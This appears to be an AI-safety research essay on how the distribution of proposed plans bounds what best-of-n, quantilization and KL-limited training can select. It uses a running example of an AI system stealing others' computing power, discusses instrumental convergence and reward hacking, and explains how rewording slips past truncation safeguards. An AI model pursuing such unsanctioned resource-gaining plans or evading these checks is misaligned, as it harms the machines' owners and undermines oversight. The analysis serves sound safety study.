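# How the distribution of proposed plans determines which high-scoring plans selection can reach

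## Proposing plans and selecting among them

Many systems decide what to do by generating several candidate plans, scoring them and carrying out one that scores well. For example, a language model may write twenty answers to a question, which a second model then ranks. A chess program examines some of the possible lines of play and follows the one it rates best. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes most optimization as using a function to score the options in a space and choosing one that scores highly.

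When a system proposes plans and selects among them by score, the outcome depends on the score and on which plans are proposed, and how often. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns scores that leave out something people care about. But even a high-scoring plan can't be selected if it is never proposed. This matters a good deal for plans that gain money, computing power or influence that nobody meant the system to have, because a well-known argument holds that such plans tend to score highly.

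### An example: a week's computation in a day

Suppose a system has one day to finish a computation that would normally take a week. A language model writes candidate plans, and a scoring program estimates how likely each plan is to finish on time. The candidates fall into three kinds, whose shares are invented for this example and stay the same throughout.

| Kind of plan | Share of proposals | Score |
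|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scheduling: run the jobs in a better order on the machines already available | 90% | lowest |
| A better algorithm: rewrite the computation so that it needs less work | 9.9% | higher |
| Taking other people's machines without permission | 0.1% | highest |

The scoring program scores plans only on time. Reordering the jobs seldom saves six days. A better algorithm might, if it works. Using several thousand stolen machines would almost certainly save that much, so the plan to steal them gets the highest score, although the system's owner would want the better algorithm.

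### Terms

A *plan* is a course of action that a system could carry out, from a single action to a long sequence with branches. "Start the largest job first" is a plan, and so is "rewrite the slowest routine, test it on a small input, and restore the old code if the results differ". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses the fully general version of this idea, called a strategy, which specifies what the agent does at every point where it may face a choice. The paper also describes "language agents", in which a plan is a piece of text. A user states an objective, a language model writes a plan, and the system carries it out automatically, revising it as results come in.

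The *proposal distribution* gives the probability that a system generates each candidate plan, before any scoring. The middle column of the table shows it for the example. The distribution's *support* is the set of plans with probability above zero. All three kinds of plan in the table have members in the support, but a plan to bribe the manager of a data centre is outside it if the model would never write one.

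A *resource-gaining plan* acquires money, computing power, access or influence beyond what the task's owners meant the system to use. Taking strangers' machines counts, but renting extra machines with money the owner budgeted for the job does not, even though it also gives the system more computing power. The *base rate* of a kind of plan, written *p*, is the total probability that the proposal distribution gives to plans of that kind. In the example, *p* = 0.001 for resource-gaining plans.

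The *score* is the number the system uses to rank candidates. It may differ from what people want, as the estimated chance of finishing on time does here. A *selection rule* is a procedure for choosing one of the scored candidates, such as "take the first plan with at least an even chance of finishing on time". A selection rule *reaches* a plan if it has a more than negligible probability of returning that plan within the number of samples it is allowed. In the example, a rule that draws a single candidate barely reaches theft, since it returns theft once in a thousand runs.

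*Coverage* is the probability that a distribution gives to the best answers, and it determines how many samples the system needs to find one. The better algorithm appears in about one in ten draws, so coverage is decent for an owner who wants that algorithm. But if "best" means "highest-scoring", the best answer in this example is theft, and coverage equals the base rate of resource-gaining plans, so an engineer who improved coverage by that measure would raise *p*.

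A *base distribution* is a fixed proposal distribution used as a reference, either because a selection rule samples from it or because a penalty measures how far the system has moved from it. The language model's distribution when it produced the shares in the table could be used as the base. The usual measure of distance from the base is *KL divergence*. For a new distribution *Q* and a base distribution *P*, it is the sum over all plans *x* of *Q*(*x*) ln(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)), measured in nats. If each row of the table counts as a single plan, a system that always chose the better algorithm would be ln(1/0.099), or about 2.3 nats, from the base, and one that always stole machines would be ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats, from it.

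Such penalties are standard in training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of methods that train models on people's preferences, gives the usual objective as the expected score minus a constant times the KL divergence from a reference model. The penalty is used because the score comes from a learned model that has errors, and unconstrained training may move the system to wherever those errors are largest.

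### Three selection rules

Maximization over all plans is the simplest rule to state. It returns the plan with the highest score in the entire space, regardless of the proposal distribution. In the example, it returns theft, or a higher-scoring plan that the language model would never have written. A program can maximize over the moves of noughts and crosses, but nobody can inspect every plan expressible in a few pages of text, so the rule is mostly an idealization.

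*Best-of-n* draws *n* candidates independently from the proposal distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Liu and colleagues note that it needs no extra training and works with almost any model, which helps explain its popularity. They also warn that when the score is flawed, a larger *n* can make results worse, because an output that exploits the flaw becomes easier to find. In the example, best-of-*n* returns theft whenever theft is among the *n* candidates. With the same generator and score, that happens once in a thousand runs when *n* = 1 and in more than 99 runs out of 100 when *n* = 5,000.

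A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, ranked by score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximization. *New paper*, the MIRI post that announced her work, suggests as one possible base the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer reproduces the base distribution at *q* = 1 and approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action in the support as *q* shrinks towards zero. Even the most aggressive quantilizer therefore differs from a maximizer over all plans, because it never returns a plan to which the base gives zero probability.

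With *q* = 0.1, the top tenth of the proposals consists of the 9.9% that use a better algorithm and the 0.1% that steal machines, so the quantilizer returns the algorithm 99 times in 100 and theft once in 100. It never returns scheduling. Theft is ten times as likely as in the base distribution, which is the largest increase possible because the rule can make no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely. With *q* = 0.001, the top fraction contains only theft. The rule's safety therefore depends on *q* and on how rare theft is in the base distribution. The MIRI announcement states that a quantilizer is less likely to settle on plans that seize resources if the base distribution marks such plans as bizarre.

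### Why the best plans tend to gain resources

The argument that high-scoring plans gain resources is called *instrumental convergence*. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give more computing power as an example. Money, machines and access are useful for curing a disease, proving a theorem and filling a warehouse with paperclips. Nick Bostrom, who gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012, held that attaining such things raises an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and concluded that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. If all the possible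 plans for almost any goal were ranked by how well they achieve it, those near the top would therefore tend to gain resources.

### From all possible plans to the plans a system proposes

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim in Bostrom's sentence that certain things would help agents reach their goals from the inference that agents will pursue them. He accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the terms above, this objection concerns the score, because a robbery ranks low once the score includes everything the agent cares about.

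The inference can also fail before any plan is scored. Resource-gaining plans may well rank highest among all possible plans, but a working system chooses only from the candidates it has generated, whether there are twenty or two thousand. Even if the score gives no weight to ethics, the system will not carry out the highest-scoring possible plan unless that plan is among the candidates.

Formal versions of the argument mostly avoid this difficulty by assumption. Tarsney models an agent that follows a strategy with at least as much expected utility as any other strategy open to it, and calls this a substantive assumption. Every strategy available to such an agent is a candidate, even an odd one that a real generator would rarely propose. Even with this assumption, Tarsney finds only some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He doubts that the claim predicts much behaviour,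 since one often cannot tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent picks the best option. In one of their examples, a Pac-Man player can go left and die at once to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If an assignment of values makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives two new assignments under which staying alive is best. Most assignments therefore favour survival, because it leads to more outcomes. The result holds for any "retargetable" rule, even one that doesn't maximize value. Roughly, a rule is retargetable if changing its inputs can redirect its choices towards the larger set of outcomes. A player who picks among the three outcomes at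 random also survives two times in three.

They give one exception, a "stubborn" rule that heads for the ghost whatever values it receives. A limited generator has the same effect. If a system proposes only scheduling, then best-of-*n*, a quantilizer or any other rule that chooses among its proposals will return scheduling, however the plans are scored. With theft at 0.1% and five draws, the system is nearly as stubborn, since theft appears among the candidates in about one run in 200. Whether a system is retargetable towards gaining resources thus depends partly on its proposals.

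Some versions of the argument name a distribution. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay on why its author expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe, imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans one could write down, weighted by length, and keeping it only if it would achieve some technological feat beyond human ability. The essay holds that carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone. No existing system draws its plans this way, so the essay also claims that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of very able humans. This claim about the proposal distribution could be false even if everything the essay says about the space of all plans is true, and what happens on such extremely hard tasks is in dispute. The essay's account of what safety would take also depends on the proposal distribution,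 since it calls for machinery that samples from "a much narrower space of plans" and can still do the job.

### Absent, rare or common

Resource-gaining plans may be absent from a system's candidates, rare among them, or common. If they are absent, more sampling will not produce one, however highly the score rewards theft. If they are rare, as in the example, the outcome depends on how many plans the system chooses among: theft is very unlikely with one draw and nearly certain with five thousand. If they are common, selection hardly matters. A generator that proposed theft in 30% of its plans would lead to theft that often with no scoring at all, so the remedy would have to start with the generator.

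It is easy to mistake a kind of plan that a model rarely proposes for one it never proposes. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed a range of sensible strategies. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. The list is some evidence that monstrous plans are not common among the model's proposals. It cannot show that they are absent, because a kind of plan that makes up 0.1% of proposals would be missing from ten independent proposals 99 times in 100. The refusal is evidence of how the model judges such a plan once a person has suggested it, rather than of how often the model would propose it.

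Judging a system takes six steps, ordered so that an early answer can make later steps unnecessary. For example, if the system could never propose a plan that involves theft, there is no need to estimate the base rate of such plans.

1. Establish the pool: the plans that the system can propose at all.
2. Work out what the selection rule does to a rare kind of plan, given *p* and the number of draws or the fraction *q*.
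3. Estimate *p* for the actual generator. The 0.1% above is invented, and a real system does not come with a table of shares.
4. Consider how difficult the task is. Scheduling may be enough for a computation that is a few hours late, and a task on which ordinary plans nearly always fail leaves a different set of plans at the top.
5. Check whether the proposals drift. A system that writes new plans as variations on its best earlier ones, or that trains on its own winners, may have a different *p* after every round.
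6. If the design relies on a base distribution to keep it safe, as a quantilizer does, decide whether that distribution deserves the trust.

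## Which plans the search space allows to be proposed at all

A plan can be missing from a system's candidates because the system cannot express it, or because the system proposes it so rarely that it has not yet appeared. Drawing more candidates can produce the plan only in the second case.

A chess engine can propose only sequences of legal moves. In any position, the rules of chess give a finite list of these moves (twenty at the start of the game), and the engine builds each line it considers by repeatedly adding a legal move. Even if it examines billions of lines, none will include an action outside the board, such as bribing the arbiter or renting a faster processor, although either might raise the chance of winning. Changing how the engine scores positions doesn't change this. An engine that gave bishops no value would play badly, but it would still only move pieces. You can find out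 what such an engine can propose by reading the code that lists the moves.

The guarantee comes from the move list, not from the game. If somebody asks a language model to win at chess and gives it a command line on the machine that stores the game, the model can also edit the file that holds the position.

### What sets the pool

Suppose a designer wanted the system with the week-long computation to be as predictable as the chess engine. She could require every plan to be a list that pairs each job with one of the four machines the owner already has. Twelve jobs can be assigned to four machines in about 17 million ways, none of which uses a fifth machine. But the restriction also rules out the better algorithm, because such a list can't express "rewrite the slowest routine".

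The language in which the system writes plans determines which plans it can propose, so even small changes to that language matter. If a plan can identify a machine by any network address instead of by a number from one to four, the system can again propose plans that use a stranger's machine.

A system's tools determine which of the texts it writes can work as plans. A model that can only display text may write out the commands for logging in to someone else's computer, but nothing happens unless a person types them. With a terminal, the system can run them itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a related point about experiments that compare ways of optimizing a model. If a change grants access to a file system and its main effect is to expose an answer key, researchers shouldn't describe it as a short edit to the prompt. By the same reasoning, if a tool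 is added after the pool of proposed plans has been assessed, that assessment does not apply to the new system.

The size of a step and the limit on length work together. If each step is a keystroke and a plan may have fifty steps, the system can barely write a sentence. If each step is a complete command, fifty steps are enough to set up a business. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with length: ten actions per step give a thousand plans of three steps and 10<sup>50</sup> plans of fifty. (Step size also affects how much protection a quantilizer gives, which is a matter for the testing of base distributions.)

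### Why a language model excludes almost nothing

A language model writes a plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token *v* is exp(*z*<sub>*v*</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(*z*<sub>*u*</sub>) over all tokens *u*, where *z*<sub>*v*</sub> is the logit of token *v* (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so it is also positive.

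Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Invisible Leash* that softmax sampling can produce any finite string that the generation rules permit, unless certain tokens are masked. The plan to bribe the manager of a data centre is therefore technically in the support of every language model that samples this way, as is a page of random punctuation.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> strings of a hundred tokens, and most of them will never appear. Since the probabilities sum to one, at most a billion strings can each have a probability of one in a billion or more. A system that draws a million candidates has less than one chance in a thousand of producing any particular string less likely than that.

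A kind of plan can be common even if each way of wording it is rare. If each token of a hundred-token scheduling plan had a probability of one half, that exact wording would have a probability of about 10<sup>-30</sup>. Scheduling plans can still make up 90% of the proposals, because there are enormously many ways to word them. Wu and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the correct responses to a question and call the question accessible if the total exceeds a chosen threshold. They note that successes much rarer than 1/*n* seldom appear in *n* samples (the next section gives the formula).

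A few samples can give a misleading picture of which solutions a model can reach in practice. On a leg-counting task, a small model solved 4% of the questions with one attempt each and 40% with 1,024 attempts each, so the additional answers were already in its support. A version of the model with further training solved 28% with one attempt, but only 30% with 1,024. Comparing the two models at a single attempt would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which had more solutions within reach.

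In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) tested whether models can give the answers they seldom give. Their puzzles assign five entities to five values, and the stated facts leave exactly two, four or six valid solutions. They put each puzzle to several open-weight models 32 times. When there were six solutions, the most frequent one made up 58–72% of the valid answers, compared with about 26% if the models had chosen uniformly. One of the disfavoured solutions came up only 4–10% of the time. But when added facts left only one valid solution, the models gave it 95–100% of the time on average, even if they had rarely given it before. Reversing the order in which the prompt declared the values added about 40 percentage points to the share of the solution that the new order favoured.

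Added facts also make a puzzle easier, as Hou and Tang point out, so the models may never have considered the rare solutions on the original prompt. An answer with a share of several per cent is also far more common than the theft in the example. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about calling a plan impossible based on one prompt. A model that never proposes taking other people's machines might propose it readily once the prompt mentions that a neighbouring cluster is idle and has no password.

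### How truncated sampling creates real zeros

Many systems do not sample from the full softmax distribution. *Top-k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens at each position, gives every other token a probability of exactly zero, and rescales the rest. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) writes the rule as a softmax over the top *k* tokens alone. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. (That total has nothing to do with the base rate, which is also written *p*.)

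Suppose a plan begins with one of five verbs:

| First word | Softmax probability | After top-k with *k* = 3, or top-p with a total of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Rewrite | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Rent | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Borrow | 0.04 | 0 |
| Steal | 0.01 | 0 |

Plans that start with "Steal" were improbable before. Now no number of draws will produce one, even though the model itself has not changed.

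Truncation often gives zero probability to tokens that people write. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured, for five open models, how often the next token in a human-written text fell outside the set that a truncation rule would have kept. Top-k with *k* = 10 excluded about 18% of the tokens, while top-k with *k* = 50 and top-p with a total of 0.9 each excluded about 8%. Exclusions are not independent, and the paper warns against inferring the fate of passages from the rate for tokens. If they were independent, a rate of 8% would leave only about one in 4,000 human passages of a hundred tokens with no exclusions. Even so, a great deal of what people write is plainly outside the support of a truncated model.

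Truncation is a limited safeguard because it removes only particular tokens at particular positions, and the same kind of plan can be worded in many ways. The model in the table can no longer begin a plan with "Steal", but it can still write "Rewrite the job script so that it also runs on the physics department's machines". Truncation would rule out theft only if every wording of it required an excluded token, and nobody can check every wording.

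*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains how which tokens have zero probability can also depend on *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones at any temperature. Top-p's cutoff depends on the probabilities themselves, so when it is applied after temperature scaling, a higher temperature lets in tokens that a lower one excluded. Temperature by itself removes no tokens, but Garcés Arias and colleagues note that a software library's default settings may apply further truncation the user didn't ask for.

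A designer can assign zero probability more usefully by masking every token except those that spell a valid list of jobs and machines. The language model can then propose the same 17 million plans as the scheduler, and the designer can state in one sentence which plans are excluded. We should call a plan impossible only if we can identify a rule in the plan format, the sampling settings or the tools that excludes every version of it. Otherwise, we can at most call the plan improbable, and we need to estimate its base rate.

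### Searching over ideas instead of answers

Even when the search space allows a plan, the search method affects whether the plan turns up within a realistic number of draws. Independent draws from a language model are often minor variations on one approach. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a group of models found 144 distinct strategies for 20 mathematics problems in one run, 167 after two and 177 after three. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026), doubling the independent attempts from 32 to 64 per theorem produced no new proofs, while attempts that started from varied proof outlines kept producing them.

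An early remedy was PlanSearch, which Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) describe in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. It searches over ideas before the model writes any code. The steps are these:

1. The model lists a few observations about a programming problem, typically three to six.
2. The program forms every subset of at most two observations, including the empty one. Five observations give 16 subsets.
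3. For each subset, the model derives further observations, and the program again forms subsets.
4. For each resulting combination, the model describes a solution in ordinary language. The program then has it suppose that the solution is wrong, criticize it and describe another.
5. The model turns each description into pseudocode and then into Python, which usually yields 300 to 400 programs.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 55.6% of problems within 200 ordinary samples and 77.0% within 200 PlanSearch samples. GPT-4o solved 60.6% and 73.0%, respectively. The paper's summary compares the 77.0% with the 60.6%, but those figures come from different models. All these runs used top-p sampling at 0.95, so the gain did not come from loosening the truncation.

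Wang and colleagues also found evidence that ideas were the bottleneck. They had GPT-4o-mini write 25 programs for each of 375 solution sketches. The success rate for a given sketch tended towards either 0% or 100%, so success depended mostly on whether the idea was right. PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single attempt, because spreading probability over more ideas leaves less for the most likely one. For o1-mini, a model that already reasoned at length before answering, PlanSearch raised success within 200 samples only from 90.8% to 91.3%.

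Newer methods train the model to produce more varied solutions. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each problem in sequence, each time showing it the earlier ones and asking for something different. They then trained the model to produce each of the five from the problem alone, without checking whether any was correct. Success within 100 samples rose by 10.8 to 12.5 percentage points on three coding benchmarks, and the trained model solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original had failed in 200 attempts each. Training on five solutions written without seeing the earlier ones gained at most 1.8 points, so most of the gain came from showing the model its earlier attempts. Raising the original model's temperature, which they tried on one benchmark, recovered much of the lost success, but the programs that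 passed remained more alike in structure.

In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had a model list or map out distinct approaches, then trained it on solutions that followed them. They tested it on two benchmarks not used in training, focusing on problems that the original model solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The original model's average success on these problems within eight samples was 0.9%. Training on independent samples raised this to about 2%, even with 16 times as many samples per problem, whereas training on four varied approaches raised it to about 7%. Training only on varied solutions that were wrong still raised it to about 5%.

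This makes the new solutions likely enough to be found in practice, though it doesn't enlarge the support in the strict sense, since softmax had given them some probability from the start. The experiments covered programming, mathematics and story planning, and did not directly test resource-gaining plans. But an instruction to produce something different from the last ten ideas tends to make the most common plans less likely. In the example those are scheduling plans, so a designer who adds such an instruction to find the better algorithm sooner should expect *p* to change as well, and should measure it again.

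### Short plans that delegate

A limit on a plan's actions or length excludes much less if a single step can delegate the work. "Run this program" may be one of only five permitted actions, but it allows anything a program could do on that machine. "Hire someone to finish this by tomorrow" is seven words long and contains no technical steps, but the person hired may take thousands of steps, possibly including some that the system's designer had prohibited.

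One can check whether an action list is really closed by looking at what each action takes as input. "Run job 7 on machine 2" takes two numbers from short lists, so someone could list all its effects in advance. Nobody could do that for an action that takes a program, a message or a payment. If a system may send e-mail, the plans it can propose include asking a recipient to do anything that person might do on request. Chess is also safe in this respect, because no move lets another program choose what to play.

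Delegation also makes resource-gaining plans harder to count. Suppose that one proposal in fifty hires a contractor, and that one contractor in twenty would use stolen machines. Delegation would then lead to theft in one proposal in a thousand, the same rate as explicit theft in the example, although none of the proposals that hire contractors mentions theft. A base rate estimated from the wording of the plans would miss the thefts by contractors.

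### The argument that a quantilizer is an optimizer with a short output

Delegation is also central to an argument that quantilizers are a failure. According to this argument, a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction *q* of strategies does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that must write its strategy in log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits. Keeping one strategy in a million corresponds to about 20 bits, less than three characters of text. Researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output and had mostly found the idea unsatisfactory. If a quantilizer is equivalent to such a restriction, then by this argument it is unsatisfactory too.

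The proof has two halves. Write *n* for log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*), so that *q* = 2<sup>-*n*</sup>.

The quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer because short strategies are common in the base distribution. If that distribution favours short strings, so that a string of *n* bits has a probability of about *q* = 2<sup>-*n*</sup>, the best strategy that fits in *n* bits makes up about a fraction *q* of the base. A quantilizer that keeps the top *q* therefore keeps nothing worse than that strategy.

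The optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer because it can output short instructions for finding one of the quantilizer's strategies. A pseudorandom generator, a program that yields the same random-looking sequence every time, can draw a long list of strategies from the base distribution. About one entry in 2<sup>*n*</sup> belongs to the quantilizer's top fraction, so the first such entry almost certainly lies within the first 10 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Its position takes roughly *n* + 3 bits to write down. The optimizer can output "generate the list, go to this position and do what it says", which takes *n* bits plus a constant, and it will choose that output unless it has a better one.

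Both halves depend on how bits encode plans. The second half fails for a chess engine, which has no move that runs a program. It also requires a short program that generates the list. A few lines of code can list random programs, but listing plans as a language model would propose them requires the model itself. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, by Aboulalaâ's figure, so the "constant" is very large unless the optimizer already has access to a copy.

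The first half requires a base distribution in which a plan's length determines its probability. If the base is instead the actions a person might take, a program that seizes a network might be quite short, but hardly anyone would run it. Measuring length in the code that best fits the base distribution *P*, where a plan *x* takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*x*)) bits, restores the equivalence. If each kind of plan in the example counts as a single plan, scheduling takes 0.15 bits, the better algorithm 3.3 and theft 10. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 corresponds to a limit of 3.3 bits, which is barely enough for the algorithm and far too little for theft. But "short" now only means "common in the base distribution", so the argument no longer gives a reason to expect dangerous plans to be short.

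The constant is a problem even where the encoding is favourable, because each extra bit halves *q*. In the example, the setting that returns theft once in a hundred runs (*q* = 0.1) and the one that always returns it (*q* = 0.001) are only 6.6 bits apart, so an equivalence that holds up to a constant of 20 or 30 bits cannot distinguish them. The optimizer and the quantilizer can also behave differently when their scores are equal, because the optimizer returns its best plan every time, while the quantilizer spreads its choices over the whole top fraction.

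So the argument works well against quantilizing over all programs weighted by length, since nobody has grounds for thinking that destructive plans are rare in that base distribution, but it is weak against a base in which they are rare. It also shows that choosing how to encode plans is part of choosing the base distribution. A designer who has the same model write its plans in Python instead of English has changed the base, even if she keeps *q* the same.

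## How much selection can raise the share of a rare kind of plan

A language model can write almost any plan, but it writes some kinds very rarely. Whether a system carries out a rare kind of plan depends on how far its selection rule can raise that kind's share above its base rate *p*. Best-of-*n* and quantilization each limit this increase, whatever the score rewards. How close a system comes to the limit depends on the score, especially on which plans get the very highest scores.

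### The ceilings

Best-of-*n* can return a resource-gaining plan only if it has drawn one. Each draw produces one with probability *p*, so the chance of drawing at least one in *n* draws is at most the sum of the individual chances, *np*. In the computation example *p* is 0.001, so ten draws lead to theft in at most 1% of runs, even if someone designed the scoring program to reward theft.

The draws needn't be independent for this ceiling to hold, but each must produce a resource-gaining plan with probability *p*. The ceiling can therefore fail when a system uses the scores of earlier candidates to write later ones, as tree search and repeated refinement do.

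If the *n* draws are independent, the chance that none is a resource-gaining plan is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If those plans also score above all others, best-of-*n* returns one whenever it draws one, so this formula gives their exact share of the system's choices.

A quantilizer samples from its top fraction *q* in proportion to the base probabilities, so a plan in that fraction with base probability *P*(*x*) ends up with probability *P*(*x*)/*q*, and a plan outside it ends up with zero. Adding this up over all resource-gaining plans gives a share of at most *p*/*q*. (The rule's guarantee about expected harm rests on the same step.)

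For theft, which has the top scores in the example, the two rules give nearly the same results until *n* approaches 1/*p*:

| *n*, or 1/*q* | Theft under best-of-*n* | Theft under a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 100% |

The chance that *n* draws include no theft is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *n* gives the number of draws needed to find at least one theft with confidence 1 − *δ*, which is about ln(1/*δ*)/*p* for small *p*. With *p* = 0.001, an even chance takes about 700 draws, 95% confidence about 3,000 and 99% confidence about 4,600. The same formula applies to plans the owner would welcome, so if a brilliant idea and a theft each come up once in a thousand proposals, any number of draws is as likely to turn up the theft as the idea.

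The better algorithm is neither at the top nor at the bottom of the ranking, so calculating its share requires one more formula. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-*n* returns a particular output, assuming no two outputs have the same score. Let *F* be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than this output, and *G* the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-*n* returns the output when none of the *n* draws scores higher than it but not all score lower, which happens with probability *F*<sup>*n*</sup> − *G*<sup>*n*</sup>. The difference *F* − *G* is the output's base probability, and *F*<sup>*n*</sup> − *G*<sup>*n*</sup> is at most *n* times that difference. Best-of-*n* therefore makes no plan more than *n* times as likely, just as a quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/*q*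 times as likely.

The same formula works for a whole kind of plan that occupies a band in the ranking. Scheduling makes up the lowest-ranked 90% of proposals, the better algorithm the next 9.9%, and theft the top 0.1%, so best-of-*n* returns the algorithm with probability 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. This probability is 64% at *n* = 10, peaks at about 95% around *n* = 45, and falls to 90% at *n* = 100 and 37% at *n* = 1,000. At *n* = 45, 4.4% of runs end in theft, so if the owner thinks theft is much worse than a late computation, she should use fewer draws.

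### Why the highest scores matter most

In the example, every theft outscores every other plan. The scores of real kinds of plan usually overlap, with some thefts scoring lower than good scheduling plans. The effect of strong selection then depends on the share of resource-gaining plans in the *upper tail*, the small fraction of proposals with the highest scores.

Suppose resource-gaining plans make up 1% of proposals and the rest are ordinary plans. Scores for both kinds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for ordinary plans and 1 for resource-gaining plans. If selection keeps only plans that score above 3, about 2.28% of the resource-gaining plans and about 0.135% of the ordinary plans remain. As fractions of all proposals, these are 0.01 × 0.0228 = 0.000228 and 0.99 × 0.00135 = 0.00134, so resource-gaining plans make up about 15% of the plans that remain.

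A second case is the same except that the scores of resource-gaining plans have a standard deviation of 0.5, so they cluster more tightly around 1. The table gives resource-gaining plans' share of the surviving plans in both cases.

| Plans kept | Share when the standard deviation is 1 | Share when it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 1% |
| Score above 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Score above 2 | 6.6% | 1.0% |
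| Score above 3 | 15% | 0.02% |
| Score above 4 | 30% | below 0.0001% |
| Score above 5 | 53% | below 0.0001% |

In the first case, the share of resource-gaining plans keeps growing as selection gets stronger. In the second, mild selection triples the share. Stronger selection then almost eliminates it, because a score of 3 is four standard deviations above the average for resource-gaining plans but only three above the average for ordinary ones. Resource-gaining plans score one point higher on average in both cases, so an engineer who compared the average scores of a few plans of each kind could not tell the cases apart. She would have to compare the best plans of each kind, which takes far more samples.

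The thresholds in the table also require very different amounts of search. In the first case, about one proposal in 640 scores above 3, one in 22,000 above 4 and one in 1.7 million above 5. A quantilizer that kept everything above 3 would return resource-gaining plans 15% of the time, although its ceiling *p*/*q* is above 100% and so rules nothing out. The ceiling is the worst case, and a system can stay well below it if ordinary plans also score highly. To reach the 53% in the last row, a system would have to keep fewer than one proposal in a million.

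*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies the same competition between correct and incorrect answers. It divides the behaviour of best-of-*n* into four patterns, including steady improvement and *reward hacking*, where the selected outputs score well because of errors in the scoring. When scores are normally distributed, reward hacking can appear if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. More incorrect answers then fall in the upper tail, so they can get the top scores at large *n* even if they score worse on average.

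The paper also derives a warning sign of excessive sampling that can be checked using only the scores, without knowing which answers are correct. But it was designed for scores that separate correct from incorrect answers, and the paper leaves open the case in which incorrect answers score higher on average. If theft counts as the incorrect answer, incorrect answers score higher on average in both cases in the table.

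### Limiting each plan or limiting the average change

Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can each make a plan at most ten times as likely. A limit on KL divergence does not cap the increase for each plan, because KL divergence is an average over the new distribution and can stay small even when one plan becomes enormously more likely.

Suppose the base distribution gives a plan a probability of one in a million. Training raises this to one in a hundred and scales every other plan down slightly to make room. The KL divergence from the base is

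0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08 nats.

That is a tiny distance for a change that makes a plan 10,000 times as likely. Best-of-2 can move more than twice as far from the base, up to 0.19 nats, but can at most double any plan's probability. A quantilizer would need a *q* of 0.0001 or less to make a plan 10,000 times as likely, putting it at least 9.2 nats from the base.

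The same gap appears in the computation example. Best-of-6 stays within one nat of the base distribution and leads to theft in at most 0.6% of runs. But the distribution within one nat that makes theft most likely gives it a probability of about 22%. An engineer who knows only that a system is within one nat of its base distribution can't tell whether theft is limited to 0.6% of runs or could occur in about 22%.

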